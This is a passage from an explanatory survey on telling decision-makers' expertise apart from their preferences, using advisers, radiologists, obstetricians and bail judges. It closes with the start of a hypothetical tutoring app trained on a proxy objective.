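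The paper calls an action of this kind *expertly targeted*. Let $X$ be the features available to the algorithm, and let $U$ be a fact that only the adviser can discover, such as whether the student has trouble walking. The action $A$ and the outcome $Y$ are each 0 or 1, with 1 meaning that the adviser acts or that the student does well. The notation $do(A=1)$ means that someone makes the action happen, as an experimenter would, rather than just observing that it did. The effect of acting on students with features $x$ and hidden fact $u$ is then

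$$\delta(x,u)=P(Y=1\mid do(A=1),x,u)-P(Y=1\mid do(A=0),x,u).$$

For a student with a particular $x$ and $u$, the adviser's action is expertly targeted if it meets three conditions.

- **It is effective.** The action makes a good outcome more likely, so $\delta(x,u)>0$.
- **It is targeted.** The hidden fact makes the adviser more likely to act: $P(A=1\mid do(U=u),x)>P(A=1\mid do(U=1-u),x)$.
- **It is effective because of the targeting.** The action helps this student more than it would help a similar student without the hidden fact, so $\delta(x,u)>\delta(x,1-u)$.

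Under the last condition, a good outcome doesn't count as evidence of expertise if it didn't depend on what the decision-maker learned about the case. For example, if a course gives everybody an A, an adviser who recommends it to a student after a long conversation has helped that student, but the same recommendation would have helped just as much without the conversation.

This idea is narrower than expertise as Hüyük and colleagues define it. A doctor who gives a drug to exactly the patients with a relevant genetic marker has expertise in their sense, but if the marker is in the database, none of the doctor's actions are expertly targeted. Expert targeting depends on what a person adds to a particular set of data, so the same doctor's actions could stop counting as expertly targeted when the hospital starts recording more information.

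#### Why records can't establish it

*Discretion in the Loop* proves that nobody can detect expertly targeted action from records of $X$, $A$ and $Y$ alone, however many records there are. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical records, although the action is expertly targeted in only one of them. In the following version, 80 students have the same recorded features, and all of them will fail a course unless they get advice.

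| Adviser | Students | Number | Get advice | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | With the hidden fact | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Attentive | Without it | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Random | All alike | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The attentive adviser spots and advises the 40 students who are certain to benefit, along with half of the other 40, for whom advice works only half the time. This policy meets all three conditions. The random adviser picks 60 students at random and gives advice that works five times in six, whoever receives it. Both advisers leave the same record of 20 students who got no advice and failed, 10 who got advice and failed, and 50 who got advice and passed.

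An experiment that gave everyone advice could distinguish the two advisers, because 75% of the attentive adviser's students would pass, compared with 83% of the random adviser's. Among the students the attentive adviser actually advises, the pass rate is also 83%, and the gap between that and 75% comes from choosing the right students to advise. Shahn and Stensrud proposed a similar check for surgeons.

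### Testing for information outside the data

Records can't prove that an action is expertly targeted, but they can sometimes give reason to doubt that it is. Among students with the same recorded features, expertly targeted actions should still be associated with outcomes, unless two influences cancel exactly. For example, the adviser might pick students who were going to do badly, and the advice might help them just enough to bring them level with everyone else.

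*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a test of whether a human forecaster has knowledge that no algorithm could extract from the available data. The test covers predictions rather than actions. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency physicians who see patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, a condition for which hospitals already have a common risk score. They argue that their results support having experts work with an algorithm even when the algorithm is much more accurate than the experts.

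The adviser version of the test works as follows.

1. Pair up students whose recorded features are nearly identical.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two students' actions, leaving their outcomes as they were. Do this for all the pairs to make one shuffled dataset, and repeat until there are 1,000 of them.
3. In each dataset, count the mismatches, meaning students who had the action but not the good outcome, or the good outcome but not the action.
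4. Compare the real data with the shuffled data. If the real data have fewer mismatches than almost all the shuffled datasets, the actions contain information about outcomes that the recorded features don't.

If four of the 1,000 shuffled datasets have fewer mismatches than the real one, the p-value is 5/1,001. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if actions and outcomes were unrelated among similar students. Because advisers may deliberately pick students in trouble, the researchers also run the test in reverse, to see whether an action goes with worse outcomes.

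A positive result means less for actions than for predictions. A private forecast can't change what happens to a patient, so if it is related to the outcome among similar patients, the forecaster must have known something that wasn't in the data. Advice can change the outcome, so a positive result might mean only that the advice works. The random adviser above would pass this test easily. *Discretion in the Loop* proves that such an association guarantees that the action affects somebody's outcome, or that hidden facts influence somebody's chance of receiving it, or both. It doesn't guarantee that any effect is good.

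### Advisers at Georgia State University

The researchers applied the test to a trial at Georgia State University, which assigned 1,037 students who started in 2016 to either ordinary advising or an intensive programme. The programme combined computer alerts about struggling students with regular reviews of each student's degree plan. Students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. Eleven institutions ran the same trial, but only Georgia State saw significant benefits. The people running the programme may therefore have mattered as much as the software.

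The programme's five advisers logged 5,269 meetings, and for each one they ticked the interventions they had made from a list of 20, such as telling a student to see an instructor or get career counselling. Of the 1,037 students, 517 were in the control group and had no logs. After also removing students with missing information, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings to analyse. They tested whether each kind of intervention in a given semester was related to a grade average of at least 3.5 that semester or to enrolling again the next semester, and found that five kinds were.

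| Intervention | Related outcome | Corrected p-value | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 | 1,810 |
| Tell student to make an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 | 1,035 |
| Tell student to correct schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 | 503 |
| Warn about progress towards degree | Lower grades | 0.050 | 666 |
| Discuss recommended schedule | Enrolling again | 0.040 | 1,601 |

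#### How strong are the results?

With 20 interventions and two directions, there were 40 tests for each outcome. Even if no intervention were related to the outcome, about two tests would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It roughly multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, counting from the smallest.

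The researchers applied the correction separately to each outcome, which is a lenient choice. Based on the published values, at most two of the five interventions would still have passed if all 80 semester tests had been corrected together. This is partly because 1,000 shuffled datasets can't produce a p-value below 1/1,001, which a correction for 40 tests can raise to 0.040 and a correction for 80 to 0.080. More shuffling might have produced smaller p-values, so the calculation doesn't show that the findings are wrong, only that they passed narrowly. Separate tests found no significant relationship between first-year interventions and outcomes after four years.

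Some findings also depend on details of the analysis. One adviser used only 10 of the 20 categories, even when that adviser's written comments described other interventions. The paper reports that leaving out this adviser's students doesn't change the results, but in its table the corrected p-value for discussing a recommended schedule rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The finding about degree plans holds for grade averages of at least 3.5 but not for thresholds of 3.0 or 3.75. Telling students to make an appointment is the only intervention that passed every version of the grades test, and the students who got this advice had lower grades.

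Another limitation is that the researchers matched students mainly on facts from when they enrolled, such as high-school grades, test scores and expected family contribution. They didn't match students on grades from previous college semesters, because the test isn't designed for data that change over time. An adviser could therefore pass the test by warning every student who had poor grades last semester, even though those grades were in the university's database. So a positive result doesn't show that advisers had information that would be unavailable to an algorithm with up-to-date records.

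#### What "2 out of 3" means

The abstract estimates that two out of three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The figure comes from adding up the last column of the table. The five kinds of intervention that passed the test account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions that advisers logged, or 67%. This is the share of interventions that belong to a kind the test failed to rule out, not the share shown to be expert. The researchers did not examine each intervention for expertise, and a kind could pass if advisers targeted it well in only a minority of cases or, as the random adviser shows, with no expert targeting at all.

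The researchers acknowledge this and looked for better evidence in the advisers' written comments, which make the negative results seem less worrying. When advisers explained why they told a student to make an appointment, the reason was usually that the student hadn't made one or had missed one. Some comments mention students with nowhere permanent to live or no money for books. It is more likely that advisers gave this advice to students who were already in difficulty than that the advice lowered their grades. If so, these advisers resemble the teacher in the earlier example, who helps the students with the lowest marks. But a university could also easily record missed appointments and give that information to an algorithm.

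The comments weaken one of the positive results. Students often came in to ask about next semester's schedule, and a student who does that is probably planning to enrol anyway. Advisers also discussed a recommended schedule with most students by default, so the decision to do so involved little targeting. Any skill was in what they recommended. One adviser wrote about trying to find inspiring classes for a student who was in college mainly because of pressure from his or her father. On the checklist, this looks the same as reading out a standard list of courses.

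### When decision-makers know about the test

The Georgia State advisers were trying to help students, and nobody had yet applied a statistical test to their decisions. People who know that others will judge their expertise by their decisions may decide differently. Babichenko studies an extreme case, in which a decision-maker and an adviser care only about which of them an outsider will judge to be better informed. As in the example near the start, one of them is better informed, and the outsider never sees what the unchosen option would have yielded.

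When both parties simply favoured the option they thought best, no amount of data could reveal who knew more. Surprisingly, the outsider can find out if both are trying to win. Babichenko considers *scoring tests*, which give each round a score and declare a winner based on the long-run average. Suppose there are $n$ options, all with positive payoffs, and both parties choose at the same time. If the decision-maker's option pays $u$, the score for the round is

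$$s=\begin{cases}u & \text{if both choose the same option,}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{u}{n-1} & \text{if they choose different options.}\end{cases}$$

The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or more, and otherwise the adviser wins. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. The amount at stake depends on the payoff.

For example, suppose a safe option always pays 2, and a risky one pays 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the decision-maker knows that the risky option will pay 3 this time, choosing the safe one with probability 3/5 gives an expected score of zero whatever the adviser does, because $\tfrac35\times 2=\tfrac25\times 3$. If the risky option will pay 1, choosing the safe one with probability 1/3 has the same effect. A decision-maker who knows the payoffs can switch between these probabilities and never fall below zero on average, which is enough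 to win.

Now suppose that only the adviser knows. The decision-maker must use the same probability in every round, and no single probability is right for both cases. The best choice is 3/5, which is safe when the risky option pays 3. But when it pays 1, the adviser can recommend it, making the expected score $-\tfrac35\times 2+\tfrac25\times 1=-0.8$. The average over all rounds is −0.4, so the adviser wins. Babichenko proves that this scoring rule identifies the better-informed party for any number of options, even if the options and the information change from round to round.

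#### The cost of identifying the expert

The drawback is that the decision-maker now chooses badly on purpose. Suppose everyone knows that option 1 pays $K$ and option 2 pays 1, where $K$ is large. A sensible decision-maker would always take option 1. Under the test, let $q$ be the probability of taking it. If $q$ is too high, the adviser will recommend option 2 and the score will be negative, and if $q$ is too low, the adviser will recommend option 1, with the same result. The decision-maker is safe only when the two sides balance:

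$$qK=(1-q)\times 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

If option 1 pays 9, the decision-maker takes it only one time in ten, and the average payoff is 1.8 instead of the 9 they would get by always taking it. In general, if option 1 pays $K$, the average is $2K/(K+1)$, which never reaches 2 however large $K$ is. The rule makes the decision-maker's behaviour depend on the expected payoffs, but in reverse, so they take the best option least often.

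A more sophisticated scoring rule can do only a little better. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the achievable payoff. Half is a very low standard, because a coin toss between two options with positive payoffs achieves at least that on average. The proof shows that any successful test must make the decision-maker's behaviour change when the better option changes, which is possible only if the decision-maker acts partly at random, even when the right choice is obvious.

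If one party sees the other's choice before choosing, no scoring test can always identify the better-informed party. Babichenko thinks this case is more realistic in politics, where the opposition usually responds to the government's decisions.

There is an exception when one option is safe, the other is risky and the adviser speaks first. Rounds in which the decision-maker plays safe count for nothing, and the rest are scored by how much the advice turned out to be worth. A better-informed decision-maker can then expose bad advice by taking the risky option whenever the adviser is wrong, even if that means following advice to take a risk that the decision-maker knows will fail. This test doesn't work if the decision-maker goes first. An adviser may know that playing safe was a mistake but can't prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out.

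#### Ways around the problem

These results apply only to tests that score every round the same way. Babichenko also describes a test that checks which party is better informed only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the other rounds, the decision-maker has a reason to choose well, because there is a small chance that the payoffs from those rounds will help determine the winner. Only 1,000 of the first million rounds would involve distorted choices, and their share keeps shrinking, so almost nothing is lost in the long run. However, the public would have to wait a very long time to judge a government this way.

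It is simpler for the two parties to take turns making the decisions. An outsider can then compare the payoffs each achieves, and a party wins by making good decisions.

Asking for forecasts would also help, but forecasting skill is hard to test. According to Babichenko's summary of earlier work, including a 2003 paper by Sandroni, it is impossible in general to distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing. A real expert must be able to pass the test whatever the truth turns out to be, but an uninformed forecaster who chooses predictions at random in a suitable way can pass many such tests too. Later researchers got around this by requiring less of the test or assuming more about the world.

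Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. In Babichenko's setting, both parties could predict the payoff of the option the decision-maker chooses, and the outsider could pick the party with the smaller average squared error. The better-informed party would win by forecasting honestly, and nobody would need to know what the payoffs of the other options would have been.

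## Separating skill from preference in doctors and judges

We usually see only the decisions doctors and judges make, not forecasts that would show their beliefs regardless of their preferences. Two of them may decide differently because one gets more information from each case, or because they get the same information but disagree about which kind of mistake is worse. Economists have found ways to tell these explanations apart, but only by making assumptions about preferences that the expertise formula doesn't require.

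Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, divide a decision into two steps. A radiologist first assesses how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, and the accuracy of these assessments is the radiologist's *skill*. The radiologist then decides how high that likelihood must be to justify a diagnosis. This cutoff depends on *preferences*, meaning how bad the radiologist considers a missed case compared with a false alarm. Much of the earlier research assumed that people differ only in the second step.

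### Skill sets the curve, preference the point on it

Suppose 1,000 patients have chest X-rays and 100 of them have pneumonia. Dr Reyes and Dr Lind each sort the X-rays into three piles.

| Doctor and patients | Likely | Unsure | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes, 100 with pneumonia | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Reyes, 900 without | 20 | 160 | 720 |
| Lind, 100 with pneumonia | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Lind, 900 without | 30 | 270 | 600 |

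Each doctor can use a strict cutoff and diagnose pneumonia only in the "likely" pile, or use a loose cutoff and diagnose it in the "unsure" pile too. The *true positive rate* is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the doctor diagnoses as having it, and the *false positive rate* is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the doctor diagnoses as having it.

| Doctor and cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Errors, misses counted ten times |
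|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes, strict | 80% | 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| Reyes, loose | 98% | 20% | 2 | 180 | 182 | 200 |
| Lind, strict | 60% | 3% | 40 | 30 | 70 | 430 |
| Lind, loose | 90% | 33% | 10 | 300 | 310 | 400 |

A *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for every possible cutoff. Loosening the cutoff moves a doctor up and to the right along their curve, with more true positives and more false positives. Reyes's curve is above Lind's at every false positive rate between 0 and 1, so Reyes is more skilled. Chan and colleagues show that having a higher curve is the same as being more informative in Blackwell's sense, and so better for any purpose. If two curves cross, neither doctor is more skilled.

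Suppose Reyes thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, while Lind thinks they are equally bad. Reyes's best choice is then the loose cutoff, and Lind's is the strict one. A hospital that counted errors would find 182 for Reyes and 70 for Lind, and might well conclude that Lind is the better radiologist. But Reyes would make only 40 errors if asked to make as few as possible. If each miss counted as ten errors, Lind could do no better than 400, while Reyes would score 200.

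### Pneumonia diagnoses by 3,199 radiologists

Chan and colleagues used records from the Veterans Health Administration, the largest health care system in the United States. They started with about 5.5 million chest X-rays that its emergency departments ordered between 1999 and 2015. After dropping repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with few cases, they had 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

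Their method requires each radiologist to see a similar mix of patients. Emergency departments generally send an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so once an analyst accounts for time and place, the match between patient and radiologist should be close to random. The researchers checked this by testing whether 77 characteristics of the patient and the X-ray order predicted which kind of radiologist read the X-ray. They found small imbalances in the full set of 104 local units. In 44 units that they selected because patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, the other characteristics were very nearly balanced too.

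The records reveal missed diagnoses but not false alarms. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia. A patient who has pneumonia but goes home without a diagnosis will probably return, so the researchers counted a miss whenever a patient without an initial diagnosis received one within the next ten days.

Radiologists differed a great deal in both their diagnosis rates and their miss rates. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

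#### The pattern that preferences alone can't explain

If all radiologists were equally skilled, they would all be on the same curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnosed ten more patients in every 1,000 would avoid at most ten misses, because each extra diagnosis catches at most one case. So on a graph of miss rates against diagnosis rates, the slope would be between −1 and 0.

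Chan and colleagues found a positive slope, meaning that patients whose radiologist diagnoses pneumonia more often are more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia. The slope was even steeper in the 44 well-balanced units, and it stayed well above zero under all 1,024 combinations of controls they tried. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

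This is strong evidence because it does not rely on a theory of how radiologists reach their decisions, but it depends on near-random assignment and on patients returning to a hospital in the same system. The main results held when the researchers looked only at patients who used that system heavily, and when they counted only misses serious enough for hospital admission.

The finding also undermines a popular research method. Many studies use the random assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges to estimate the effects of a sentence, or do the same with doctors and treatments. The usual version assumes that all the judges or doctors rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Applied to these radiologists, the method would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. *Deterrence Effects*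 raises the same objection to studies of judges, since the standard design attributes every difference between judges to their preferences.

#### Why less skilled radiologists diagnose more

To measure how much skill and preferences each contribute, Chan and colleagues had to add a model. Each patient has a hidden severity $v$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and has pneumonia if $v$ exceeds some level $\bar v$. The radiologist doesn't see $v$ but does see a signal $w$, and the correlation $\alpha$ between the two is the radiologist's skill. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs $\beta$. The best policy is to diagnose pneumonia when $w$ exceeds

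$$\tau=\frac{\bar v-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)}{\alpha},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. At this cutoff, the patient's chance of having pneumonia is exactly $1/(1+\beta)$.

The estimated average of $\beta$ is 6.71, meaning that a miss is almost seven times as bad as a false alarm, so a typical radiologist should diagnose any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 13%. A skilled radiologist can be nearly certain that most healthy patients are healthy, and so puts their chance of pneumonia far below 13%. A less skilled radiologist is left with many doubtful cases, which are safer to diagnose because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

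Estimated skill, measured as a correlation, ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. If 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, as the researchers estimate, and both radiologists have a $\beta$ of 6.71, the formula implies the following rates.

| Skill | Diagnosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.93 | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Although the two radiologists have identical preferences, the less skilled one diagnoses more patients and misses more cases, as in the data. Lower skill doesn't always lead to more diagnoses, however. A radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays would put every patient's chance of having the disease at 5.1%, below the 13% cutoff, and so would diagnose nobody.

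#### How much skill explains

Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if all radiologists had average skill but kept their own preferences. Differences in diagnosis rates shrank by 39%, and differences in miss rates by 78%. Giving all radiologists average preferences but their own skill levels reduced differences in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on differences in miss rates. The percentages needn't add up to 100, because each comes from removing one source of variation while the other remains.

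These figures are less certain than the positive slope. The records give only one point for each radiologist, and many curves could pass through it. To pick one, the researchers assume normal distributions, which produce a family of curves that never cross, so each point lies on only one of them. They then use the curve's slope at that point to infer how the radiologist weighs misses against false alarms. They also have to assume that a third of the patients were at no risk of pneumonia, since many had X-rays for other reasons, such as a broken rib.

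In the simulations, making all radiologists use the same cutoff made outcomes worse, even with the best uniform cutoff, because the reduction in false alarms didn't make up for the extra misses. A uniform cutoff could have helped if radiologists differed only in preferences and not in skill. Letting the cutoff depend on skill helped slightly. Having two radiologists read each X-ray closed 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis, but this is an upper limit because it assumes that their errors are unrelated.

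"Preferences" here can include the effects of mistaken beliefs. Chan and colleagues point out that if a radiologist uses too strict a cutoff because they overestimate their own skill, the consequences are the same as if they cared too little about misses. In the model, this error would count as a preference. More skilled radiologists also spend longer on their reports but write shorter ones, which suggests that "skill" includes effort and clear communication.

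### Caesarean sections in New Jersey

The radiologist study measures skill using patients' later diagnoses. Currie and MacLeod (2014), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, instead start with how strongly a doctor's decisions respond to differences between patients. They studied about a million births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006, in which doctors chose between a caesarean section and a natural delivery.

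They first used medical facts from the birth records, such as whether the baby was breech or the mother had had a caesarean before, to predict how likely each woman was to have one. This gave each woman an index $h$ of how suitable a candidate she was. They then fitted a separate equation for each doctor $j$,

$$P(\text{caesarean})=F(\theta_j h+\gamma_j),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The intercept $\gamma_j$ represents the doctor's general inclination to operate. The slope $\theta_j$ represents how much the decision depends on the patient's condition, and Currie and MacLeod treat it as a measure of diagnostic skill.

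The slopes average about 1 but range from 0.58 at the 1st percentile to 1.49 at the 99th. If $F$ is the logistic curve and the intercept is 0, a woman with a 12% chance of a caesarean under standard practice would have a 24% chance with a doctor at the 1st percentile of responsiveness and a 5% chance with one at the 99th. For a woman with an 88% chance under standard practice, the corresponding figures would be 76% and 95%.

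An increase of one standard deviation in each kind of skill goes with the following changes.

| Change | Lower-risk half of women | Higher-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Better diagnosis: caesareans | −15.5% | +5.5% |
| Better diagnosis: bad outcomes | −15.3% | −9.1% |
| Better surgery: caesareans | +16.5% | +8.7% |
| Better surgery: bad outcomes | −55.3% | −50.4% |

Bad outcomes include complications for the mother, injuries to the baby and the baby's death within 30 days. Better diagnosis helped mothers mainly in the lower-risk group, where it spared some unnecessary surgery. It reduced deaths among babies only in the higher-risk group. The much larger figures for surgical skill are harder to interpret because the researchers used each doctor's rates of bad outcomes to measure that skill.

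The share of births by caesarean in New Jersey rose from 24% to almost 40% over the period. Currie and MacLeod argue that telling doctors to operate less in response could do harm, because some higher-risk women were not having caesareans they needed. Two doctors with the same overall rate can have quite different results, depending on whom they operate on.

#### What the slope leaves out

A steep slope is evidence of skill only under certain conditions. If doctors take no account of patients' wishes or of anything missing from the records, the model gives

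$$\theta_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_I^2+1/D_j}},$$

where $D_j$ is the precision of the doctor's own assessment of patients and $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the error in the researchers' index. Because $\sigma_I^2$ is the same for everyone, only diagnostic skill can then make one doctor's slope steeper than another's.

A doctor's slope will also be flatter, however, if some decisions depend on something other than $h$, such as patients' wishes or, in Dr Moss's case, medical facts that the birth record lacks. Currie and MacLeod cite research suggesting that patients' wishes explain little of the variation in treatment, but this doesn't rule out an effect of unrecorded medical facts. The same concern applies to replacing doctors with software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), a paper on radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues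 observe that full automation may not be the best policy if people have information that the AI lacks.

The index also reflects what New Jersey doctors usually did, which isn't necessarily what they should have done. A doctor who closely followed a mistaken consensus would have a steep slope. When Currie and MacLeod built the index only from doctors whose patients had few bad outcomes, it ranked the women in almost the same order. Their stronger evidence is that patients of responsive doctors had better outcomes. But the women were not assigned to doctors at random, so some of that difference could come from which women chose which doctors.

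### When an algorithm beats a judge

Judges in the United States decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared these decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released. In its simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% while jailing the same number of people, or reduce the jail population by up to 42.0% with no increase in crime.

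This large difference may reflect preferences as well as skill, because judges may care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. One has no family and a 20% chance of missing court. The other is a single parent with a 25% chance. The algorithm releases the first, and the judge releases the second to avoid separating a parent from their children. If the only measure is missed court dates, the algorithm scores better, even if the judge knew both probabilities exactly.

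Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted-payoff bias*. An algorithm that beats a judge on the measured outcome may do worse overall on what the judge wanted. They checked some of the most likely omissions. A judge might worry most about violent crime or racial inequality, but the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also lowering the percentage of jailed defendants who were African-American or Hispanic. These concerns therefore can't easily excuse the judges' decisions, though a concern that nobody measured still could.

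Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in their setting made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. This shows that the overrides were bad only to the extent that the judges should have been pursuing accuracy.

### A test that allows for many preferences

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) tests for mistakes without having to guess what a judge wants. The test is whether any preferences within a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making what Rambachan calls *systematic prediction mistakes*.

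In this class of preferences, a judge dislikes both releasing people who then miss court and detaining people who would have turned up. The relative weight of these two errors can be anything, and it can vary between judges and with characteristics of the defendant, $x_0$, that the analyst chooses. For instance, a judge might be more lenient towards young people. All other recorded characteristics, $x_1$, can affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. The judge may also know things that aren't in the records.

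Such a judge has a single cutoff for all defendants with the same $x_0$, and releases those whose risk is below it. Every group of released defendants must therefore have an average risk no higher than the cutoff, and every group of detained defendants an average risk no lower. This gives the condition

$$\max_{x_1}\;P(\text{miss court}\mid\text{released},x_0,x_1)\;\le\;\min_{x_1}\;\overline{P}(\text{miss court}\mid\text{detained},x_0,x_1).$$

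Nobody sees whether detained people would have turned up, so the bar on the right-hand side marks the highest rate consistent with the data. Rambachan proves that the judge's decisions fit some set of preferences in the class if and only if this condition holds for every $x_0$.

#### A numerical example

Random assignment helps put bounds on the unknown rate. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants, all of the same race and age group. Of every 100 with a clean record, the strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 10 miss court.

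Even if all ten people the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the total would be only 20 in every 100 defendants. The strict judge released six of these 20, so at most 14 of the 40 people the strict judge detained, or 35%, would have missed court.

Suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants with a long history of missing court, and 45% of them miss it again. No single cutoff can explain the judge's decisions, because it would have to be at least 45% to explain these releases and at most 35% to explain the detentions. Private information can't explain them either, because under any cutoff, each person released must have seemed less risky than each person detained, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom.

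#### Results for New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, focusing on the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in total. Comparing every combination of characteristics would have left only a few cases in each group, so Rambachan trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

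| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The headline figure of "at least 20%" is the lowest number in the last column and corresponds to five of the 25 judges. The published version, Rambachan (2024), gives the same lower bound. The figure provides little information about the city's less busy judges.

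The last row is odd, because letting preferences depend on more characteristics should make decisions easier to explain. This probably happened because Rambachan sorted defendants by risk separately within each race and charge group, so the rows compare different sets of people.

The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences between the safest and the riskiest defendants. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that every judge passes if the test covers only the middle of the risk range. When the outcome included new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed. When the test allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, violent crime and other crime separately, at least 20% failed, so a special concern about violence does not explain the result.

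Using an algorithm only for the defendants at the extremes, where these judges made mistakes, did at least as well as the judges for every weighting Rambachan considered of the two errors. Replacing the judges completely improved on their decisions for some weightings, but for others it reduced a cautious estimate of social welfare by up to 25%.

#### What the test has to assume

Rambachan also proves that the test cannot detect mistakes unless both of its main assumptions hold. If every recorded characteristic could affect a judge's preferences, some set of preferences could explain practically any decisions. If the data put no limit on how many detained people would have missed court if released, practically any decisions could also be explained, because the judge might have had perfect private information about those people.

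The assumption about preferences is more doubtful. Rambachan and Ludwig discuss family circumstances, which the New York data don't include. These would threaten the conclusion if they made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to detain them, as with the single parent described above. If such parents were common enough in one of the high-risk groups, a judge who predicted every risk correctly could fail the test.

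New York asked judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, which is some reason to discount this possibility. By that standard, a judge who released parents out of sympathy was departing from the job, though not making a prediction mistake. The data also predate 2019 reforms that changed when New York judges could set bail, so the share of judges who would fail today may differ.

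### What assumptions about preferences add

The expertise formula makes no assumption about a doctor's preferences, but the doctor's score still depends on them. Suppose antibiotics help all patients with pneumonia by the same amount and help no one else, so that the treatment effect depends only on whether a patient has pneumonia. The predictive expertise of the two radiologists in the first example is then as follows.

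| Doctor | Strict cutoff | Loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Lind | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Reyes scores higher than Lind with either cutoff. But Reyes prefers the loose cutoff and Lind the strict one, so an analyst who measured their actual decisions would get 0.22 for Reyes and 0.34 for Lind and rank them in the wrong order. The loose cutoff lowers the score because it adds many patients for whom treatment is pointless, even though Reyes treats them deliberately. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each radiologist applies one cost ratio to all patients, which lets them estimate the curve and the cutoff separately.

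Assumptions about preferences can also rule out policies that are expert only in a technical sense. The requirement in an earlier section, that the chance of treatment never falls as the benefit rises, excludes the harmful and odd-number policies but not the misinformed one. By Rambachan's stricter reasoning, if a doctor values larger benefits, sees all the features and has the same cutoff for everyone, every treated patient must gain at least as much as every untreated one. The misinformed policy fails this test in the original 27-patient example, because it treats a patient who loses 1 and leaves untreated a patient who would gain 2.

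The teacher who helps the students with the lowest marks fails both requirements. But an analyst who knew about that aim could let the cutoff depend on the mark a student would get without help, and the teacher would then pass Rambachan's test. Each allowance like this makes people less likely to fail the test for having unusual aims, but it also makes real mistakes harder to detect. If the analyst let the cutoff depend on all three features of the 27 patients, even the doctor who treats only those who will be harmed would pass.

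## Proxy objectives in learned systems

Every calculation so far began with an outcome already chosen, such as years of life, pneumonia or missed court dates. The expertise formula doesn't depend on how good or bad each value of the outcome is, so an analyst doesn't have to decide how much a year of life is worth. But someone still has to choose years of life as the outcome, and the score can change completely with that choice.

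Developers often train a machine learning system on a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, a hypothetical tutoring app decides whether to show each student a game. The game either raises or lowers the student's time in the app by one hour a week, and either raises or lowers their next test mark by one point. Each effect is positive for half the students, and the two effects go in the same direction for 75% of students. The developers want higher marks but train the app to increase time spent, so it learns to show the game to exactly the students who will then spend more time in the app.

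| Effect on time | Effect on marks | Students in every 8 | Sees the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | Yes |
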